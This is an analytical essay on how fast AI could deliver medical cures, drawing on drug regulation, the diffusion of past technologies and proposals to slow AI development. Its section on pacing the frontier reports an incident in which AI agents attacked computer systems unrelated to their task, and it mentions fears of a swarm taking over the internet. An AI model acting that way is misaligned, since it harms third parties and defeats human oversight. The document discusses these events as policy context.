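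According to Teslo, Australian sites can begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones. She bases this on informal interviews with people in the industry, so the figure is rough. The faster start would save months out of a ten-year process, but it would matter more if, as she argues, AI needs data from many small human trials to improve its predictions, because each round of learning would start sooner.

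In June 2025, the US FDA announced vouchers for a few high-priority drugs, which it promises to review in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. OpenAI reports that the agency has also begun using AI in its own reviews since the start of 2025, and that in December 2025 it qualified its first AI tool for drug development, which helps assess liver disease in trials.

A bolder change would allow approval of treatments designed for a single patient. In early 2025, doctors treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that a team had designed in six months for that child's mutation. A conventional trial is impossible when only one person has the exact mutation. That November, the FDA's leaders outlined a route to approval for such treatments, based on evidence from a few patients and a clear biological reason to expect success. This approach could suit many rare genetic diseases, where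 AI might design a different therapy for each family, but it would not suit a pill for millions of healthy people.

In April 2025, Britain set a target of cutting the setup time for commercial trials from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026. New regulations that took effect in April 2026 combine the regulator's and the ethics committee's reviews into one process. If a drug needs three trials in a row, saving 100 days on each would bring it to patients about ten months sooner.

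These reforms are too recent to show up in figures for drug development times, which got longer in 2025. Even if all of them work as planned, they will save perhaps a year or two, mostly in paperwork and review.

Redesigning the trials themselves could save more time than any of the recent reforms, and it requires no new science. In a platform trial, several drugs share the same hospitals, rules and placebo group, so researchers can add a new drug without setting up a new trial. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from a platform trial for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. It assumes that a combined phase 2 and 3 trial would take 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for separate phases.

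AI might replace some of the placebo group as well. Mahajan describes a company, Unlearn.AI, that uses records from past Alzheimer's trials to predict how patients would have fared without treatment. If this halved the number of patients a trial needed, it could cut about eight months from the current average recruitment time. The remaining patients would decline no faster, so follow-up would take just as long.

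### AI-discovered drugs in patients

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of programmes using AI at small drug companies recently passed phase 1, a substantially higher share than at similar companies not using it. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few programmes using AI have reached the end of phase 3 to compare.

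An earlier analysis found the same pattern, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The analysis covered 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Nearly 90% of those that finished phase 1 succeeded, but only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to the historical average. Both percentages come from small groups of molecules.

One explanation is that phase 1 mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug, while phase 2 tests whether it works. Most of the programmes in Roland's sample used AI to design a molecule against a target biologists already knew. A well-made molecule is less likely to harm people, but it won't help them if the target has little to do with the disease. Some critics add that AI companies have chosen well-understood targets, where safety problems were less likely from the start. If so, AI may deserve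 less credit even for the phase 1 results.

Success in phase 1 also has a limited effect on the final number of drugs. If AI raised it from 47% to 75% and changed nothing else, 10.6% of drugs entering trials would reach the market, instead of 6.7%. Even a perfect record in phase 1 would only raise the figure to 14.2%. Most of the possible gain is in phase 2, and would come from better targets. According to Deep Phenotype, drugs aimed at a gene with a known link to the disease in humans are already 2.6 times as likely to succeed. An AI that understood diseases well enough to find more such targets would be much more useful than one that only designed better molecules.

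Rentosertib is the best-known case in which AI was used to choose both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The project reached phase 1 less than 30 months after it began.

In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a phase 2a trial in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. This is encouraging, since the disease normally only gets worse. But only 18 patients took that dose and 17 took the placebo, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety. More than three years had passed since phase 1 began, so the human trials had already taken longer than the discovery.

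Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is one of the furthest along in trials among drugs described as AI-discovered. The software company Schrödinger and its partner Nimbus designed it with physics simulations and machine learning, and Nimbus sold it to Takeda. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is debatable, because the simulations relied on conventional physics and the drug's target was already well known.

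Isomorphic Labs has yet to test a drug in people. If it began its first trial in January 2027 and took the current median of ten years, the drug would be ready in 2037, just after the deadline Amodei gave investors. Accelerated approval usually saves three years, which could move that date to 2034.

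## How long inventions have taken to come into use

An approved drug cures nobody until doctors prescribe it and patients take it. Many technologies have likewise worked well for decades while helping few people. Economists who write about AI often compare it to the electric motor.

### Why factories gained so little from electricity at first

American factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. The economic historian Paul David traced what happened next in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The figures below for electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery come from David's *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

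| Year | Electricity's share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Productivity took even longer to respond. In American manufacturing, output per unit of labour and capital grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what had to change inside the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts and pulleys carried the power down to each machine. The shafts turned all day even if workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single motor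 drove more than a thousand looms. The power was cleaner and steadier, but the factory worked much as before.

Engineers then divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came from the next step, called unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work instead of in rows beneath a shaft, and alter one department without shutting down the others.

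Owners were slow to make these changes largely because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $8 per item to run and an electric one costs $6, and that building and equipping either kind adds $3 per item. A new company would choose electricity, at $9 an item instead of $11. But a company that had already paid for a steam factory would keep running it for $8. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half will still be running on steam after 20 years, even though everyone knows electricity is better.

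Other delays also slowed the electrification of factories. Power companies did not cut their prices much until about 1914–17. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), adds that architects and engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before enough of them had experience with the new approach. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds that many manufacturers did not electrify despite the large gains from doing so, and points to finance and infrastructure as reasons.

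Electricity may not fully explain the faster growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave companies a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have affected most manufacturers, as both electricity and higher wages did.

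### Steam, computers and the cost of reorganizing

Steam was slower still. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates that steam added almost nothing to the growth of British labour productivity before 1830. Its contribution peaked after 1850, at about 0.4 percentage points a year.

Computers followed a similar path in less time. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David thought it was too early to expect large gains, because computers had spread only about as far through the American economy as electricity had through American factories in 1900. Productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s but slowed again about a decade later.

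David also thought companies had used personal computers in the way that was easiest, much as factory owners had first used motors. Office workers produced better-looking letters and reports, but they spent time on formatting, backups and new software, and their companies hardly changed how people worked together. Measured output also missed some real benefits, such as the gain to customers when airlines began taking telephone bookings around the clock.

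Reorganizing can make a company look less productive at first. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 workers spend two years redesigning its operations instead of making products, so output falls by 10%. If the redesign then lets the firm produce 20% more than it originally did, it makes up the lost output within a year and is ahead after that. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and recovery the "productivity J-curve".

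The J-curve makes early productivity figures hard to interpret, because a technology that will eventually transform the economy and one that will prove useless can both show no gain for years. David himself warned that some of the money spent during such a transition goes to approaches that fail.

### How long countries waited

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and David chose electricity because its gains had come late. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

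Reliable records of when a country first used a technology are rare, so Comin and Hobijn worked out the date from how its use grew. Their method, which Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain in an earlier draft, relies on the fact that growth is usually very fast at first and then levels off. After adjusting for national income, they fitted a curve that amounts to:

m = a + bt + c ln(t − T)

Here m is the logarithm of the amount in use, such as the tonnage of steamships, t is the year, and T is the year of adoption. The other letters are constants. The last term adds c/(t − T) to yearly growth, which is c/5 five years after adoption and c/50 after 50 years. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country must have adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and then looked for the T that best fitted the data for each of the other countries.

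The first American patent for steam and motor ships dates from 1788. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates are not exact. Comin and Hobijn discarded almost a third of all their estimates because they placed a country's adoption of a technology more than ten years before its invention. They kept 836 of 1,278 estimates.

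The 45-year average measures how long a typical country waited before it began using an invention seriously. The leading countries waited much less time, and in every country the invention then took more time to reach most of the population.

Newer technologies have also come into use sooner after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the study to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years.

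| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all the technologies, those invented a century later had lags about two-thirds shorter. But the lowest figures exaggerate the improvement. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries still without a network are left out. The 4G figures also measure how many people live within range of a signal, not how many use it, and companies could often put the new equipment on existing masts.

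The lag for solar power depends heavily on the starting date. The first practical solar cell appeared in 1954, but for decades solar cells were far too expensive to supply a power grid. Much of the 56-year lag was therefore spent improving the invention. Amodei counts from the point when AI is already better than Nobel Prize winners, so lags counted from a crude first version are likely to be too long for his purposes.

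### Is medicine an exception?

Amodei expects medicine to avoid most of these delays. He argues that people usually adopt a technology when they can choose for themselves, and that technologies whose adoption stalls, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision.

The figures from Fink and colleagues suggest that medical inventions take about as long to come into use as other inventions. Kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery had average lags of 13 to 19 years, about the same as personal computers and mobile phones. But these operations need surgeons and well-equipped hospitals, so a pill should be much easier to introduce.

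HIV drugs spread quickly in some places and slowly in others. In 1996, doctors learned that a combination of three drugs could suppress the virus for years. American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the next year. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than 20 million people with the virus in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them.

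An Indian manufacturer had by then offered a generic version for about $350 a year, and rich countries had begun setting up large funds to pay for treatment. By the end of 2006, ten years after the discovery, about 2 million people in poorer countries were on treatment, a little over a quarter of those who needed it. Worldwide, the drugs reached half of all people with HIV in 2016. Part of that delay was medical, since the World Health Organization did not recommend treating everyone with the virus until 2015.

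Oral rehydration solution, a drink of water, sugar and salts that replaces the fluid people lose through diarrhoea, has spread even more slowly. Doctors in Dhaka showed in 1968 that it worked for cholera patients, and in 1971 it cut the death rate in a refugee camp from about 30% to under 4%. The ingredients cost a few cents, yet more than 50 years later, fewer than half of young children with diarrhoea receive it.

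Price cannot explain the limited use of oral rehydration salts, and neither can politics, because parents and local health workers can choose the treatment themselves. One difficulty is that the salts prevent dehydration without stopping the diarrhoea, so they can seem not to work. Zachary Wagner and other researchers sent actors posing as fathers of sick children to health workers in India. They found that health workers did not prescribe the salts mainly because they wrongly believed patients did not want them.

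The pills for hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver, may be the closest precedent for the cures Amodei expects. Since late 2013, a course of about three months has cured more than 90% of the patients who take it. Yet only about a third of the people diagnosed in the United States over the next decade had cleared the virus by the end of that decade. Worldwide, about a fifth of people with the disease had received treatment by the end of 2022. The first of these drugs had a US list price of $84,000, and many patients feel well for years and don't know they have the virus.

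Egypt did far better. Its government negotiated a very low price for the drug, tested almost 50 million people in seven months and treated more than 4 million. Even a country that isn't rich can deliver a cure within a decade, but it needs a cheap drug and a government determined to find the patients.

Amodei's claim is therefore mostly right about urgently ill people in rich countries, who got HIV drugs within months. It is much weaker for people who feel well or can't pay, and for treatments that don't seem to help. Some of his predictions, such as preventing Alzheimer's, would require treating people who have no symptoms yet.

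### Half the benefits for the poorest countries

Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. HIV drugs reached little more than a quarter of patients in their first ten years, although they had the support of activists and billions of dollars in foreign aid.

His guess also requires faster adoption than it first appears, because many of the treatments would not exist at the start of the period. Suppose regulators approve new treatments at a steady rate over the ten years, and each spreads steadily to half the patients in poor countries within a decade of approval. At the end of the period, the average treatment has been available for only five years and reaches a quarter of those patients. For the average to be half, each treatment would have to reach every patient within ten years of approval.

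Amodei expects faster progress than in the past because he thinks AI could plan distribution better than people do and some inventions would be easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that people need only once would be much simpler to provide than a treatment for every infection. Scientists might also release mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease, so health workers would not have to reach each patient.

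The eradication of smallpox is the best precedent for Amodei's ten-year timescale. The World Health Organization began its intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred about ten years later, in 1977. But the vaccine dates from 1796. Governments could have attempted a similar campaign earlier, although freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot climates, became available in large quantities only in the 1950s.

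People could therefore get half the benefits within ten years if a few cheap vaccines or one-time treatments account for most of the improvement in health. This is unlikely if the main advances are expensive gene therapies or pills taken daily for life.

### How far AI has spread by late 2026

Estimates of the share of companies that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, depending mainly on what counts as use and which companies the survey covers.

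The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that it has kept rising since. Health care is slightly above the average, at 27.6%.

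Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found from the same survey that large companies use AI more than small ones. The share of companies using AI therefore understates the share of workers whose employer uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that the 18% of companies using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers.

Two higher estimates come from less typical groups. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but the figure covers only customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In a McKinsey survey cited in Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), over a third of respondents worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

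| What counts | Who | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use in at least one part of the business | Organizations in McKinsey's survey | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |
| Paying for an AI product that month | Ramp's customers | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Any use in the past two weeks | US businesses with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | October 2026 |
| Any use in the past two weeks | All US businesses | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |

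Individual workers have sometimes adopted new technology faster than their employers. About 41% of people in one American survey used generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

These figures don't show how much people depend on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. If AI let an executive do three hours' work in that time, the executive would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

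Nine in ten executives surveyed said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three. The survey predates the strongest models of 2026, and executives may be poor judges of what comes next, but their answers suggest that most companies had tried AI and few had reorganized around it.

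The adoption figures for AI and electricity also measure different things. A quarter of American businesses use AI four years after ChatGPT's launch, but the Census survey counts a business as a user if it used AI once in two weeks. Electricity supplied 5% of factory power in 1899, 16 years after its first use in a factory, and that figure is based on power capacity, which shows how much of the work electricity could do. Measured by share of working time, AI in early 2026 may have been nearer to electricity in 1899 than in 1919.

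### Could AI do the adapting itself?

David wrote that a technology like electricity needs new equipment, skills, organizations, laws and habits of mind, and that putting all of these in place usually takes "decades, rather than years". Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same of AI.

The best reason to expect AI to come into use more quickly is that it could provide some of what its adoption requires. Powerful AI could study how a hospital works, write software to connect its old systems, train its staff and answer their questions at any hour, while an electric motor could not redesign a factory or teach anyone to use it. Engineers in the 1910s had to gain experience one factory at a time, but once one copy of an AI had learned how to reorganize a laboratory, its developer could give that knowledge to every other copy. AI also runs on computers and networks that most companies already have.

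A company might not need to reorganize much to use AI. If an AI can do everything a remote worker can, a manager could give it tasks by email, as with a new employee. Founders could also build new companies around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. Mithril, the drug company with one employee, was already working somewhat like this in 2026.

Buildings and equipment are harder to change. Some old factories were still using motors to turn overhead shafts in the 1960s, about 40 years after unit drive, which gives each machine its own motor, had proved better. A university with a working laboratory is in the same position as the owner of a steam-era factory. It may keep its benches and technicians for years after robots become the better choice for a new laboratory. The robot factories that Davidson and Hadshar imagine would make replacement cheaper, but only after they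 were built.

Trust also takes time. A hospital might let AI draft letters within weeks, but it would want to see how patients fared before letting AI choose treatments unsupervised. If the important outcomes take five years to appear, the hospital would have to wait that long for the evidence. An AI's good record on past cases could shorten the wait if doctors and insurers accepted it as proof, but someone would still have to decide who is liable for mistakes.

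AI will therefore probably spread faster than electricity did, but much faster in some places than in others. A few well-funded laboratories with new equipment could adopt it almost at once, and might be enough to make the discoveries Amodei predicts. His forecast of a 95% fall in cancer deaths also depends on treatments reaching nearly all patients. Even a perfect cure would cut deaths by only 80% if it reached 80% of the patients who would otherwise die, and after almost ten years the hepatitis C pills had reached a far smaller share of patients in the United States.

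## Whether competition overrides regulation and deliberate delay

Most of the delays that held back electricity were unplanned, but governments deliberately impose some of the delays in medicine, such as the reviews a drug has to pass, and could remove them. Some people who expect fast change think competition will force governments to do so.

They argue that a country or company that drops a delay gets ahead, so its rivals have to drop it too or lose business, scientists or military power. More powerful AI strengthens this incentive. Suppose a rule adds one year to every research project. If the rest of the work takes nine years, a country without the rule finishes about 1.1 times as fast as one with it. If AI cuts the rest to one year, the country without the rule finishes twice as fast.

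The incentive would be even stronger if AI determined who won wars. In June 2026 Amodei compared a war between a nation with powerful AI and one three years behind to a fight between Second World War Marines and medieval swordsmen.

However, many rules have lasted for decades even though someone could have profited by breaking them. Voters often punish a government more for an accident than for a delay. A rule that binds every competitor also puts none of them at a disadvantage. If all airlines must make the same safety checks, none loses customers to a less careful one. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken a rule that some competitors can escape.

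### Early drug trials in China

Until 2015, companies in China waited an average of about 500 days for permission to test a new drug in people for the first time, and the drug regulator had a backlog of about 22,000 applications. The government then hired hundreds more reviewers. In 2018 it began letting companies start a trial if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days, and the average wait fell to about 87 days. In September 2025 the regulator cut the deadline to 30 working days for some innovative drugs.

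China added about 160 new drugs to the world's development pipeline in 2015 and more than 1,250 in 2024, when the United States added about 1,440.

Even China's new deadline is no shorter than the American one, which gives the FDA 30 calendar days to stop a first trial. China's advantage comes partly from letting hospital doctors try an experimental treatment, often a cell or gene therapy, on a few patients with the approval of the hospital's own committees, without waiting for the national drug regulator. Companies use the results to decide which version of a treatment to develop. Large Chinese hospitals also see enough patients to fill a trial quickly, and trials cost less to run in China.

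Western companies are paying for treatments developed or first tested in China. The Belgian company EsoBiotec first tested its treatment for a blood cancer on patients there. In March 2025, within months of the first injection, AstraZeneca agreed to buy EsoBiotec for up to $1 billion. Two months later, Pfizer agreed to pay $1.25 billion up front for a cancer drug from the Chinese company 3SBio.

The US government responded partly by restricting biotechnology work with China. In June 2025 the FDA stopped new trials that sent Americans' cells to China for genetic engineering. That December, Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal contracts involving foreign biotechnology companies that the government considers a security risk. But American officials also wanted to catch up. In April 2025 a commission set up by Congress had called for at least $15 billion in biotechnology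 spending over five years. Early in 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, complained that the country was falling behind China in early trials and proposed speeding up hospital contracts, ethics reviews and the agency's own clearance.

This is good evidence that competition can shorten a delay, though mainly at the start of the process. Companies still need FDA approval to sell a drug in the United States. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug that Eli Lilly had licensed from a Chinese company, because the main trial had enrolled patients only in China. Wanting to sell abroad can even lead a country to make its rules stricter. In 2017, in the middle of its reforms, China joined the international body that sets standards for trial data. Competition with China might therefore save a year or two at the start of a ten-year process but leave the large final trials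 much as they are.

### Three restrictions that lasted

American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned nuclear reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, as safety rules tightened, costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected. The country's two newest reactors, in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original price.

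Coal and gas companies gained from the restrictions on nuclear power, as did people who didn't want to live near a reactor. The restrictions harmed others, including everyone who breathed the smoke from coal plants, which kill far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear plants do. Other countries did build reactors, and by 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. But this put little pressure on the United States, which had plenty of coal and gas and did not compete with French power stations for customers.

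**Supersonic flight.** The United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in 1973, because the sonic boom can rattle buildings and break windows. The ban helped people under the flight paths and hurt aircraft makers and travellers in a hurry. It also applied to foreign airlines, so they could not get round it.

There was also little to gain from supersonic airliners. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner over land, but carried passengers on it for only about seven months.

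**Heritable gene editing.** In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Their own children could inherit the changes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a crime. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of 106 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it.

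Bans on heritable embryo editing protect future children, who cannot consent, from mistakes they might pass on. The bans are hardest on the few couples who cannot have a healthy child any other way. Most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A country that broke the ban would gain little for about 20 years, until the children grew up, but its scientists would immediately face condemnation abroad. The bans may still weaken, since at least two American start-ups began working towards embryo editing in 2025.

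### When rivalry wins

Armed forces adopted two of these technologies, though civilians mostly did not. The US Navy has had nuclear-powered submarines since the 1950s, and supersonic fighters are standard in many air forces.

| Restriction | Who escaped it | What they gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow approval of early drug trials | China, after its reforms | Drugs it could license worldwide within a few years | The United States began trying to speed up its own trials |
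| Strict rules for civil nuclear power | France and others | Electricity, mostly for use at home | US restrictions lasted more than 40 years |
| Ban on civil supersonic flight over US land | Nobody | Nothing | The ban lasted more than 50 years |
| Bans on heritable gene editing | One scientist | Brief fame, then prison | China tightened its law |
| Limits on military reactors and fighters | Armed forces, which were exempt | An immediate military advantage | Rivals built their own |

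These few cases suggest that a restriction erodes when breaking it soon brings a large gain and noticeably hurts rivals. The prospect of profit at home has often not been enough. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to repeal the supersonic ban, and presented both as matters of American leadership. Even if those orders succeed, the restrictions will have lasted several times as long as Amodei's decade.

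In medicine, competition will probably shorten early trials before it changes the evidence required for approval, because each country controls which drugs its doctors may prescribe. A spectacular cure could be an exception. If one country approved a treatment that clearly reversed Alzheimer's, patients elsewhere would fly there to get it and demand it at home. Patients can force such changes even without a foreign rival. American AIDS activists won faster drug approval this way around 1990.

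### Slowing AI itself

Developing AI looks much more like developing a military technology than a supersonic airliner. A better model brings its owner money within weeks, and governments expect it to bring power. Slowing AI is therefore a hard test of whether deliberate delay can survive competition.

Amodei called for such a slowdown in September 2026, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

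He proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability improvements enough for safety work to keep up, without halting them. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law got in the way. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

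*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. The agreement among these rivals is some evidence that at least one of them would accept a delay. But agreeing in public is easy, and each company could still gain by going faster than the others.

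In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes a remedy that consists partly of making caution a competitive advantage, which he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

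Anthropic's own lobbying is a reason for doubt. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a leaked bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than an existing proposal and put business interests first. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. It also rejects his comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks obey their supervisors under threat of serious government penalties.

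### How much time the delays would buy

Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

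The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, modelled these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the results.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work |
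| A 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues during it, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting periods do more because they apply to each new model, so the delays add up. All the figures are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

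The six weeks may well be expensive for Anthropic but make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Even the 60–90-day wait would provide less than half of the extra year Amodei hopes for, unless regulators extended the wait, which he would allow.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's promise of a 14-day wait grossly inadequate. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 km/h. If AI needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, as Häggström supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add at most 12 weeks.

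In July the AI Futures Project proposed a far longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

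A slowdown in America alone would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American models Chinese companies imitate would be less capable, and there would be fewer advances to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

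How large a lead the country needs depends on how much advantage a lead brings. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would let a country dominate others militarily when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a few months' lead brings little advantage, governments have less reason to give up safety rules to keep it.

### Proposed legal limits

A law could remove the disadvantage that a cautious American company has against its American rivals. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives put forward the draft SAFE AI Act in late 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it is the first bill in Congress to address pacing directly. It would let the government's AI testing centre impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing frontier models.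 The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The bill described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) would back its rules with civil fines and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Karpf finds such penalties missing from voluntary monitoring. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is likely in 2027 or 2028, it could arrive before they take effect.

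President Trump may also oppose them. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had made the argument from competition, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

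His administration has nevertheless delayed AI. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Hashim and colleagues say a rival bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Fear of what a model might do can therefore outweigh the wish to stay ahead, at least for a few weeks.

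### Slower AI and faster cures

Amodei opened the September essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, then argued for slowing AI down. If intelligence is as valuable to medicine as he believes, any delay in building better AI should also delay some cures.

He would regulate AI differently from the fields that use it. He thinks AI needs stricter rules because it quickly brings new dangers that nobody has experience handling. In medicine, he is "more worried about the regulatory apparatus slowing down progress" than about it missing important risks, because regulators built their systems for a slower flow of new drugs. He therefore wants medicines approved faster, partly by having allied countries harmonize their rules.

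Anthropic's 14-day wait follows the same division. It stops the company from using a new model to make AI more capable, but not from using it to look for drugs. Other safety measures would be harder to limit in this way. A model that can design a medicine may also be able to help design a biological weapon, so a government that blocked its release would also keep it from medical researchers.

The harm to patients depends on how long the delay lasts. Under the 2024 wording, a slowdown would postpone the start of the compressed decade but not lengthen it. The September wording counts from the present, so a two-year slowdown would use up a fifth to two-fifths of the time. A delay until 2040 would run past the 2036 deadline Amodei gave investors, although an AI short of superintelligence might still meet his definition of powerful AI.

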